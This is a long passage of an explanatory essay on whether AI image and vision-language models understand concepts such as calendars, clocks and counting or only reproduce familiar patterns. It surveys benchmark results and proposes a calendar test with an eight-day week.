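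### Reading clocks and calendars

If drawing were the only obstacle, systems should read clocks and calendars well. Saxena, Gema and Minervini (2025) tested this at the University of Edinburgh in *Lost in Time*, using seven models that take both pictures and text. They showed the models calendars for ten different years and asked for the weekdays of six dates in each: Christmas, New Year's Day, the Ides of March (15 March), an arbitrary date such as 21 November, and the 100th and 153rd days of the year.

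OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, got 80 per cent right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47 per cent, GPT-4o got 43 per cent and Gemini 2.0 got 32 per cent. The three open models scored between 12 and 20 per cent; guessing would give 14 per cent. The company-owned models did best on the famous holidays. Accuracy was much lower on less familiar dates and the counted days, where the open models scored close to chance.

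The question about the 153rd day is harder than the one about Christmas as well as less familiar, so it doesn't test familiarity alone. A person might count through the months to 2 June and then find that date on the page. A quicker method is to work out that the 153rd day comes 152 days after New Year's Day, which is 21 weeks and five days. Since 2025 began on a Wednesday, its 153rd day was a Monday. Both methods require a calculation that Christmas doesn't.

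Christmas and 21 November make a fairer comparison, because for both one finds the date on the page and reads the weekday heading above it. In an example that Saxena and colleagues print for 2020, Claude correctly gave Friday for Christmas but said that 21 November, a Saturday, was a Tuesday. Only o1 got both right. We would expect this pattern if Claude sometimes remembered the weekday of Christmas from text instead of reading it off the page. However, each model answered each question only ten times, once for each calendar.

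o1 may not have been reading the page either. Anyone who knows the year can calculate the weekday of any date without looking at a calendar. On the clocks, where no calculation can replace looking, o1 gave the exact time for only 3 of 62. The best model, Gemini 2.0, managed 14.

Many of the wrong answers were common times. Shown a clock at 12:53, four of the seven models answered 10:10 and another answered 10:09. In the six examples that Saxena and colleagues print, Qwen2-VL answered 10:10 five times and got all six wrong. On clocks set to an exact hour, all seven models got 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00 wrong, but only one got 12:00 wrong. Some of the correct answers at 12:00 may be accidental, because a model that often answers 12:00 will sometimes be right by chance. Llama 3.2 gave that answer to three of the six printed examples, none of which showed 12:00.

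A clock's appearance can be rare, as can the time it shows. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (2025), Fu, González and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 clocks showing 150 random times. Its average error was about four minutes on ordinary dials. The error rose to 23 minutes when they distorted the dial like Salvador Dalí's melting watches, and to 62 minutes when they made the hands thinner and added arrowheads, though most people would have little trouble reading such hands.

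The model mixed up the hands on 45 of the 150 clocks with changed hands. Fu and colleagues think it had learned to tell them apart by thickness, which works on most clocks but isn't what makes a hand the hour hand. Further training on 300 examples of each kind of clock reduced the errors for the three kinds to about half a minute, 13 minutes and 48 minutes, so the model improved most on the clocks it already read well.

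Mixing up the hands doesn't fully explain this result. Even when the model identified the new hands correctly, its average error was about 15 minutes. It could judge the direction of a single arrow-tipped hand almost as well as that of an ordinary one, with an error of 8.1 degrees compared with 6.5. It had the separate skills but combined them less well on an unfamiliar clock.

Current models read clocks far better than these earlier ones. In September 2025, Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces, most of which are private so that developers can't train on them. Five people read 89.1 per cent of the clocks correctly, and the best of eleven models read 13.3 per cent (Illingworth, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, 2026). The typical error was three minutes for people and an hour for the best model. By September 2026, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, scored 66.7 per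 cent, compared with 90.7 per cent for people.

ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* page explains that a model must also decide whether a clock shows a valid time, which is close to rejecting impossible cases. Other questions ask the model to add time, rotate a hand or change the time zone. The Decoder reported that, at launch, models that had read a clock correctly almost always got these follow-up questions right. This fits the competence view, since the models could reason about the time once they had read it, although their difficulty here was with seeing rather than drawing.

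These results also matter for the 10:10 study, because AI models read nearly all the clocks in it. If two readers shared a bias towards 10:10, they would agree with each other and both be wrong. Cazzaniga acknowledges this risk and reduced it by having the readers report where each hand pointed instead of the time. The bias can't be very strong, since the same readers found the requested times on 83 per cent of the clocks drawn from a diagram.

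### Counting legs and stripes

Kajić and colleagues found in *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024) that even the best image generators of the time could reliably produce only small numbers of objects, and that accuracy fell quickly as the number rose. This result alone doesn't show whether the generators were applying a rule or following patterns in their training data, because pictures of three apples are both more common and easier to draw than pictures of nine.

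A better comparison comes from the study by Rane, Ku and colleagues, which adapted the test of children's counting to image generators. Describing the objects with unusual adjectives made the generators worse at producing the right number of them. This should not affect a rule for counting, because someone who can count five apples can also count five oddly described ones. The generators were versions of Google's Parti, which is now far out of date, but miscounting still accounted for many of GPT-Image-2's failures on Abraham and colleagues' coloured shapes in 2026.

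Researchers can test models that interpret pictures by keeping the question the same and changing only whether the answer is familiar. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things. They gave birds a third leg and dogs a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and added or removed a row or column on game boards. Then they asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs, stripes, rows or columns.

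The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17 per cent on the altered ones. They gave the correct answer for 1 per cent of the three-legged birds and 2.5 per cent of the five-legged mammals. Three-quarters of all their answers were the familiar number, such as two legs for a bird.

Counting five legs is hardly more difficult than counting four, so this comes close to the comparison we want. However, a model can answer that a dog has four legs without looking at them, so the score of 100 per cent doesn't show that the models counted anything. They seem to have mostly recognised the animal and recalled a fact about it, so the fall to 17 per cent is not a fall in their ability to count.

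Two further experiments support this reading. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the altered pictures, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points, perhaps because there was less in the picture to suggest the usual answer. When they added the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the picture, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. With longer reasoning, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent and then declined.

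Vo and colleagues also made grids in which the number of marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. For that cell, the models often reported the number that would fit the pattern instead of the number shown. The models could not have learned these grids from the internet, because the researchers invented them, so these errors followed what was common in the picture itself.

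A calendar page with two 17ths is a grid of this kind. A model that checks such a page might report the second 17 as 18, because the surrounding dates imply 18. So a system that fails to find the repeated date on its own page may still know the rule and be relying on it too much.

These five models are old. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* tested later ones and found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 could consistently solve many of the image problems that the best models of 2025 had failed to solve. It still rated their geometric reasoning at a young child's level.

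A drawing game gives more recent evidence that unusual scenes remain difficult. Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026) describes a test in which nine models each drew 150 words or phrases in SVG code, and other models guessed what the drawings showed. Scores were between 70 and 87 for ordinary words, but the highest score for scenes that reverse what people expect was 34. No model correctly guessed the drawings of a cat cleaning up after a human, and most guesses for a mouse chasing a cat were wrong.

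This drift can't come from diffusion or blurred strokes, because language models wrote the pictures as code. But the game's score doesn't show whether the drawer or the guessers made the mistake. A good drawing of a mouse chasing a cat would score nothing if the guessers took it for a cat chasing a mouse. Huxiu reports mistakes by both drawers and guessers.

### Common answers in text

McCoy and colleagues argued in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that language models should show the same drift even in tasks with a mechanical procedure, because training rewards them for predicting probable text. One of their tests was a simple cipher in which each letter stands for the letter a fixed number of places away in the alphabet. The decoding steps are the same for every message. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable string of words and 13 per cent when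 it was an improbable one.

This comparison comes as close to equal difficulty as any in these experiments, and the difference is large. Counting and arithmetic showed a similar effect. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list more accurately when there were 30 than when there were 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. It was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a nearly identical calculation with no common use.

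A person decoding a cipher would also find a sensible message easier, since they can guess the rest of a word from its first letters and correct a slip that produces nonsense. So a system that scores better on probable messages may still have a procedure, though it doesn't rely on that procedure alone. McCoy and colleagues later tested o1 and found that it did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. It was still more accurate when the answer was probable, and it used less reasoning.

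### What is known about drawn calendars

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of how well image generators, current or older, draw calendars. The evidence consists of complaints on software forums, mostly from December 2025 and May 2026, which at least show what kinds of mistakes the generators make.

The calendar errors differ from the clock errors. A watch at 10:10 is a complete and familiar picture, but the wrong one. Users received calendars in which a month began with the 4th or a week had Sunday in the middle. No printed calendar has either, though the parts are common. Many calendar pages, for example, have a row that begins with the 4th, but below the top one. This agrees with Kamb and Ganguli's account of diffusion models, in which each part of a picture comes to resemble some piece of a training picture.

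Calendars also lack an obvious equivalent of 10:10. Over the 400 years in which the Gregorian calendar repeats, each weekday begins between 684 and 688 of the 4,800 months, so no starting weekday is much more common than another. Unless people photograph some months far more than others, the training data has no dominant calendar layout for a generator to default to.

Errors could drift towards the more common features of a calendar page. If weeks start on Sunday, about 78 per cent of months take up five rows. August 2026 was an exception because it had 31 days and began on a Saturday, so it needed 6 + 31 = 37 cells, two more than five rows provide. Someone following the rule adds a sixth row. A generator that defaults to five rows might leave out the 30th and 31st or squeeze them in. But printers also squeeze them in, putting the 30th in the same cell as the 23rd and the 31st in the same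 cell as the 24th, so a crowded last row would be weak evidence that an error had followed the more common layout.

February gives a cleaner comparison. It will have 28 days in 2027 and 29 in 2028, and both months fit in five rows, so the two pages are about equally hard to draw. Only 97 of the 4,800 months in the cycle have 29 days. If a generator could identify 2028 as a leap year in text, but left out the 29th in 2028 much more often than it added one in 2027, its errors would follow the common case.

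## How to test for a concept instead of a pattern

Even a correct page for February 2028 would be weak evidence that a system has the concept of a month, because the system could have copied one of the 28 possible layouts, all of which appear in the calendars for 2001 to 2028. It could also manage with seven stored pages, one 31-day month for each first day, by leaving off the last days for shorter months. It would still need to know which layout goes with which month, but it could get that from a perpetual calendar.

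To tell whether a person or machine has learned the rule for drawing a calendar or has only memorised pages, a test must include pages that nobody has printed. There seems to be no such benchmark for calendars, so the test below is a proposal. Most of its parts have precedents in research on other tasks.

### A month in an eight-day week

Suppose that a week has eight days, and that a month of 33 days begins on the sixth of them. This is the correct page:

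| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | | |

The five blanks and 33 dates take up 38 cells, which need five rows. The 33rd falls on the sixth day, like the 1st, because the 32 days between them are exactly four weeks. For a week of *w* days, a month of *L* days and *s* blanks before the 1st, and with the columns numbered from 0,

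column of date *d* = (*d* + *s* − 1) mod *w*

number of rows = (*s* + *L*) / *w*, rounded up

Someone who draws ordinary months by this rule only has to change a few numbers. A system that relies on stored pages has none that fits, and its mistakes should reveal what it used instead:

| Habit carried over from ordinary calendars | Resulting page |
|---|---|
| Seven days in a week | Six rows, with the 33rd in the third column of the last |
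| No more than 31 days in a month | Five rows, ending with the 31st in the fourth column |

If a tester varied the week from 5 to 12 days and the month from 20 to 45, and let the month start on any day of the week, there would be 1,768 possible layouts, only 28 of them ordinary. The tester should change one thing at a time, such as asking for a 33-day month with a seven-day week. If the month and the week were both longer than usual, nobody could tell which one caused a failure. A request for an eight-day week should name all eight days, since a system that had to invent the eighth name might fail for that reason alone.

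### The ten-day week of revolutionary France

A request for an invented calendar has to state the calendar's rules, which the original test leaves out. With a real but unfamiliar calendar, the rules can still be left out. One candidate is the French Republican calendar, which had ten-day weeks and was officially used in France from 1793 to 1805. Every month began on the first day of the week, so the last digit of a date gave the day of the week. For example, Napoleon's coup of 18 Brumaire took place on an *octidi*, the eighth day.

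A tester could ask a system how long the French Republican week was and then ask for a calendar page for Brumaire without mentioning the week. If the system answered "ten days" and drew seven columns, it would have failed to use a fact it had just stated. A correct page would be less informative, because all twelve months have the same layout and the system could easily have stored it.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

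Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models on counterfactual variants, which are familiar tasks with a rule changed. They describe a task as a function that turns an input *x* into an output *y* in a world *w*:

*y* = *f*_w(*x*)

For a calendar, *f* is laying out a month, *x* is the month's first day and length, and *w* includes the length of the week. Most tests change *x* and leave *w* alone. Wu and colleagues changed *w* in 11 tasks. The tasks included adding in base nine, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and placing chords on a guitar with altered tuning. In base nine, 34 + 25 is 60 because you carry at nine instead of ten, much as you start a new row after eight days instead of seven when drawing a calendar with eight-day weeks.

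A model could fail such a task because it missed the instruction. The researchers therefore included comprehension checks, easier questions that depended on the same change, such as what number comes next in base nine. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the changed tasks than on the ordinary ones.

The drawing task had the clearest examples. GPT-4 had to write code to draw a picture upside down or rotated, with a line at the top as the check. It turned the line correctly but left a house and a penguin upright.

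Most scores on the changed tasks were still better than guessing, and models that did well on the ordinary version of a task tended to do well on the changed one. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. The models also did better with familiar bases, adding more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten. A calendar test could check for the same effect by comparing the French ten-day week with weeks of nine and eleven days.

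It is hard to make a changed task exactly as difficult as the original. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. They also didn't test people, though they expected people to cope with the changed rules given enough time.

The models in that study are far out of date, but a newer experiment found a similar effect from a smaller change. It used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as digits, each standing for a colour.

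*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, co-written by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, reports an experiment that replaced the digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?" without changing the puzzles' rules. GPT-5.2's average accuracy over two runs fell from 79 to 65 per cent on the original puzzles and from 23 to 15 per cent on a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that the model had become too used to the digits through training on ARC puzzles. But the experiment was preliminary, and strings of punctuation may simply be harder for a model to read.

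### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

A solver can also get the right answer with the wrong rule. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) suggests that ARC may be too hard to be a useful test, and offers simpler puzzles grouped by the concept they require, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The benchmark covers 16 concepts, with ten puzzles per concept and three test grids per puzzle. A trick that works on one puzzle is unlikely to work on all the others about the same concept.

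Mitchell's group used these puzzles to compare the rules stated by people and by three models from 2025. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the numbers that appeared least often, sorted them and chose the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of how the digits were assigned to colours.

The group took people's rules from an earlier study and judged all the rules by hand:

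| Solver | Answers correct | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

Judged on answers alone, o3 did slightly better than people, but its correct answers were much more likely to come from an unintended or wrong rule. This difference in rules may be smaller than it looks. People saw coloured pictures and the models saw digits, so people had no digits to mislead them. The researchers also couldn't classify the rules behind about 19 per cent of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were unintended or wrong, the total share of people's correct answers that came from such rules would be about 26 per cent, though this is unlikely.

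A model might also state a rule other than the one it used. The group checked this by comparing the stated rules with the model's answers, and the two matched in more than 90 per cent of the cases examined. A calendar tester could likewise ask a system how it decided where each date goes, then check whether its page follows that method.

### Finding a planted mistake

The Potemkin study found that a model can recite a rule it can't use, so the test should also require the model to use the rule in other ways. *PotARCin* (2026) does this for ARC puzzles. It treats each puzzle as a small skill and tests that skill in five ways, including producing the output grid. It includes plausible but faulty pairs of grids, and 50 handmade puzzles kept separate from the public ones.

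For the eight-day calendar, a tester could show a system several finished pages and ask which are wrong. One might have two 17ths, and another might have all 33 dates in order but in rows of seven. The page with rows of seven looks more like a real calendar than the correct one does, so a system that judged by resemblance would rate it higher. Some pages should be correct, or a system could pass by calling every page wrong.

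The tester should show each page both as a picture and as text. If the system finds the second 17 only in the text, it probably has trouble reading the picture. If it misses the mistake in both, trouble reading the picture can't be the explanation.

Questions about dates can also test whether a system applies the rule, without requiring it to draw anything. In the eight-day calendar, the 1st, 17th, 25th and 33rd fall on the same day of the week as the 9th. A system that still used a seven-day week would answer the 2nd, 16th, 23rd and 30th.

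A system that passed each of five independent parts of a test 90 per cent of the time would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. *PotARCin* allows for this by comparing a model's results on questions of different kinds with its results on an equal number of questions of the same kind. Only a larger drop on the mixed set suggests that the model's grasp of the rule is inconsistent.

### Repeating the test

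One page is weak evidence of what a system will draw next time. When Mitchell's group ran the same 48 test grids three times, each model's rules fell into the same class (intended, unintended or wrong) all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. Even a generator that spoils a quarter of its pages will draw ten good ones in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

How a model's successes are distributed across puzzles is informative too. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 concepts, and used it to make 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63 per cent of the test grids. If it fully had the rule for some puzzles and completely lacked it for the others, it would solve either all ten grids in a puzzle or none. If every grid were an independent attempt with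 the same chance of success, it would almost never solve all ten.

| | At least one grid of ten solved | All ten solved |
|---|---|---|
| Has the rule or lacks it | 63% | 63% |
| Independent attempts | nearly 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93% | 23% |

In about 70 per cent of the puzzles, the model solved some grids but not others. It may have found a rule that covered only some cases, which would fit the view that concepts come in degrees. Or it may have found the right rule and made mistakes in applying it, which would fit the view that the failures are errors of performance. Asking the model to state its rule each time would help to decide between these explanations.

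Qwen3.5-27B was much better at finding the centre of something (83 per cent) than at putting things in order (40), judging whether things were the same (36) or counting (33). A calendar page needs all three weaker skills. However, the generated counting puzzles showed the count as stripes over the grid, an unusual format that might have made them harder. The study also covered only models whose weights are public, which are weaker than the best commercial ones.

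For calendars, the tester should score each rule separately: the number of columns, the order of the dates, repeated dates, the first day and the last date. Otherwise one missing blank before the 1st would count as 33 mistakes.

### Current scores on ARC-AGI

Systems have recently become very good at inferring new rules. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition scored 24 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25 per cent in the 2026 results, and that three other teams also passed the 85 per cent needed for the grand prize.

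Some of the leading systems write their rules as programs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model each write and test a program that turns one grid into the other, and a further stage inspects and revises their solutions. Such a system probably does more than match stored examples, because it produces an explicit rule and applies it to a grid it hasn't seen. However, the rule may not be the one the puzzle's designer intended.

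ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. A player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1 per cent for both models. Faisal gives these scores for December:

| Model | Standard software | Company's own settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
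| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examined how an earlier version of Astra played. The model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. This is close to what supporters of the world-model view ask for. Working out an eight-day week should be much easier than these games, because the request states the rules. But the games and puzzles don't test whether a system can paint the result.

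### Fair conditions

The two columns of scores differ because of what the models could remember in each. The official software lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the companies' settings also preserve its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official software. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but people can also remember their recent thoughts while they play.

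It is useful to test models both with standard software, which treats every company's model alike, and with the companies' own settings, which give a better idea of what a model can do. Someone running the calendar test should say whether the system could write code, plan in text or check its own picture, and should give the people in the comparison equivalent help, such as scrap paper and a chance to correct mistakes. People and systems should also receive the same instructions. The comparison is unfair if the people know that the tester cares about the order of the dates but the system has been told only to make an attractive page.

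A fair comparison should also allow for human mistakes. People got only 73 per cent of the ConceptARC answers right, although its designers meant the puzzles to be easy. They averaged 64 per cent on ARC's original public evaluation puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 uses measured human play as its baseline, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. No one seems to have measured how well people draw a 33-day month with eight-day weeks, but some would probably draw seven columns out of habit.

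Testers can separate seeing from reasoning by giving the same problem as a picture and as text. Without tools, o3 solved 77 per cent of the ConceptARC problems as text but 6 per cent as pictures. When it could run Python code to analyse the images, its score on the pictures rose to 29 per cent. It stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the pictures, so it sometimes understood a problem it couldn't solve.

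Leaks are harder to control. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, and models may have trained on it. The models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54 per cent on the old problems and 31 per cent on the new ones. Leaked answers could explain some of this gap, but the new problems may also be harder. Keeping test items private helps, and the ARC competition does this with its final puzzles. A calendar tester can go further by choosing the lengths of the week and month at random for each trial, because the eight-day month shown above may also end up in training data. A model could then draw it correctly from memory, as it could an ordinary December.

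### What people expect of machines

The calendar-drawing test is persuasive partly because we know what a bad page would mean if a person had drawn it. An adult who wrote two 17ths and saw nothing wrong would probably struggle with other tasks involving dates. Keyon Vafa, who also led the studies of taxi routes and orbits, worked with Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan to test whether such inferences work for language models. In their survey, described in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants saw a question that a person or a model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and predicted whether the same person or model would get a related question right. The survey collected nearly 19,000 of these predictions across 79 tasks.

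Participants predicted people's answers quite well and models' answers much less well. According to the researchers, this is because people apply their expectations about human knowledge to models, whose strengths and weaknesses are distributed differently. For example, someone who sees a model invert a matrix may assume it can do simple arithmetic.

Participants also changed their opinion of a model more after a wrong answer than after a right one, so someone who sees one bad calendar may decide that the system can't count, even though it might answer every question about the same month correctly in text. Trusting a model too much can do more harm. In situations where people gave wrong answers a lot of weight, GPT-4 did worse than simpler models because its good answers led people to trust it with related questions that it got wrong. The survey is from 2024, and Rambachan thought that people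 might get better at these predictions as they used language models more.

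## Whether the failures disappear as systems improve

Models also keep changing, which makes it hard to predict what they can do. A system that drew bad calendars in 2024 may draw good ones now, and how it improved is evidence about what was wrong with it. If a system only reproduces patterns, training it on calendars should improve its calendars but do little for its clocks, bicycles or spiders. The system has probably learned something more general than its training examples if one improvement fixes many related failures, including some that nobody trained it to fix.

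A good test would use old requests, which companies may have trained on, and new ones of the same kind and difficulty. A system that had learned only the old examples would improve only on those. Nobody seems to have made this comparison carefully with image generators, but some people have rerun old requests and others have invented new ones.

### Seventeen requests, tried again

In 2022, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave DALL-E 2 ten odd requests, such as a rabbit with four ears. Gary Marcus's essay on form and function, from autumn 2022, included seven more, among them the bicycle with its pedals in orange. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2024) gave all 17 to ChatGPT. It had three attempts at each, with Davis explaining what was wrong after every failure, and got 6 right. Davis repeated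 the exercise in July 2025 under the same title (Davis, 2025), and ChatGPT got 13 right. The only 2022 result the two reports mention is for a table with a glass top and wooden legs, which DALL-E 2 drew correctly in two of four images.

The new successes included the four-eared rabbit, a bicycle with green wheels and a violin without a bridge. In 2024, ChatGPT had written that the violin's strings would lie flat against the body, but all three of its pictures had a bridge.

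Both reruns used GPT-4o, but between them OpenAI replaced the separate image generator with one built into the model. This change probably explains much of the improvement in colours, numbers of parts, missing parts and labels, since engineers are unlikely to have fixed all of these one at a time. However, the requests had been public since 2022, and OpenAI may also have changed the training data.

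Most of the remaining failures were about how things work. ChatGPT drew a coffee cup full of holes that still held its coffee. When Davis objected, it agreed that the coffee would leak and offered a cup with a solid inner lining, then drew almost the same cup again. It could draw a bicycle without wheels but could not draw the chain properly. Davis also made a new request for a bicycle with both pedals visible. One attempt had unusable pedals, and another had only one. Supporters of the world-model view would expect such failures to last longest, although Lawson's cyclists also had trouble with chains.

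### New examples for old ones

Marcus has often replaced his examples as systems improved. The best known, from 2022, is a horse riding an astronaut, which is much rarer in pictures than an astronaut riding a horse. In *Image generation*, Marcus tried it on Google's Imagen 4 in June 2025, and none of the four pictures was correct. He granted that the lettering was far better than before. He also asked for a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch that showed 3:20 on her right. Both Imagen 4 and OpenAI's o3 got this wrong. When he asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, it drew a tree growing out of the monkey. It acknowledged the mistake but could not correct it.

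A horse riding an astronaut is no longer a reliable example of a picture that systems fail to draw. Willison (2026) shows a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Gemini had more difficulty. In *It's like déjà vu all over again*, Marcus describes getting the horse onto the astronaut only after several rounds of prompting, and then in one picture out of three. He separates two questions that are often confused in such examples: whether a skilled user can eventually get the right picture from a system, and whether the system can be relied on to interpret a request.

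Marcus's later examples are harder. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, he discusses a drawing of a bicycle on which the label "rear brake" pointed to the large rear gear. Many modern bicycles have a disc brake there, but this one had an older kind of brake higher up. The system seems to have combined the labels for one design with the drawing of another, as we would expect if it put together familiar pieces without knowing what they do. Marcus then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and got one with a handlebar shaped like a saddle. He admits that the average person couldn't draw this either, though someone who knew bicycles would see the mistakes. Labelling remains a weak point more generally, and Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) said in August that it "still goes badly wrong".

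Image generators have also struggled with a simpler request. Keleher asks every new generator for the silhouette of a spider without its left front leg, and reports results in *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*. Gemini drew eight legs, though it detected its failure. ChatGPT Images 2.0 left out the wrong leg, and attempts to correct this produced a five-legged spider with a piece of the unwanted leg floating beside it. Someone more skilled later got the right spider after a few attempts. ChatGPT Images 2.0 had immediately ranked first on the Image Arena leaderboard, which ranks generators by users' preferences, with what The Next Web called the largest lead ever recorded there. A generator can evidently become much better at making pictures people like and still have trouble leaving out a particular leg.

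Broader tests also suggest that general improvement doesn't always help with unusual pictures. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested generators on scenes that contradict scientific knowledge. Some models with better basic skills, such as Qwen-Image, often did worse on these scenes than weaker models. The paper suggests that what a model has learned about the real world can interfere, an effect it calls "prior lock-in". But Nano Banana Pro, one of the strongest models, did well throughout, so the effect isn't inevitable. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that it was hard to generate clear pictures of things like animals with the wrong number of legs. Some pictures were rejected because they were ambiguous or badly drawn, so the rejections don't measure how often the generators drew the usual version instead.

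Calendar requests are also difficult because they leave so much unstated. *Easier Painting than Thinking* (Li et al., 2026) tested 38 image models on 1,080 prompts and checked the pictures against about 13,500 yes-or-no questions. All the models had difficulty inferring what a prompt only implied, and were worse at this than at combining the things it named.

These results don't cover the newest systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced a new image model on 4 November, but nobody seems to have published its results on Davis's requests or the spider.

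Progress is also hard to judge from counterexamples alone, because critics look for failures and publish the ones they find. If a generator fails on only 2 per cent of requests, someone who tries 50 has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Counterexamples can therefore remain easy to find while the failure rate falls a long way. Reporting how many requests the critic had to try would be more informative.

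### The image bet

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon be able to combine the parts of a scene as a prompt described. Vitor thought this would require "an actual internal world model", which the systems lacked. They agreed on five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, the best generator could draw three of the five. It would have ten attempts at each prompt and would need to get every detail right in at least one of them.

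Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the history:

| Date | Generator | Prompts drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

People disagreed about some of the scores. Alexander gave Imagen three out of five in September 2022 and declared victory, but readers objected, and reviewers at Surge AI, a company that labels data, accepted only the picture of the cat in a top hat. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five. In 2025, the writer Gwern, whom both sides had agreed on as judge, ruled that Alexander had won. Gwern counted the basketball in one picture as red because the whole image had a yellow tint.

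The bet's terms were generous. A generator that drew each scene correctly only one time in ten would have a 65 per cent chance of getting a given scene right at least once in ten attempts, and so about a 77 per cent chance of winning. GPT-4o did far better than the terms required, drawing all five scenes correctly on the first try.

Chen reports in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that DALL-E 3 got the cat prompt right in nine of ten pictures but never put the bell on the llama's tail. Conwell and Ullman found similar unevenness in DALL-E 2. Eighteen months after Chen's results, GPT-4o could draw both the cat and the llama correctly.

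In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but denies that the systems have mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, and a company can train on any known problem. He offered a new prompt with five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed on it four times in a row.

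This prompt is harder than Alexander's five because it asks for several unusual things at once. A generator that got each character right 70 per cent of the time would get all five right in only 17 per cent of its pictures, and would fail four times in a row nearly half the time. GPT-4o was probably not that good, since its first picture got at least three of the characters wrong. But the failures don't show that it could draw only scenes it had seen, since Marcus himself found that it could draw a scientist at a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it.

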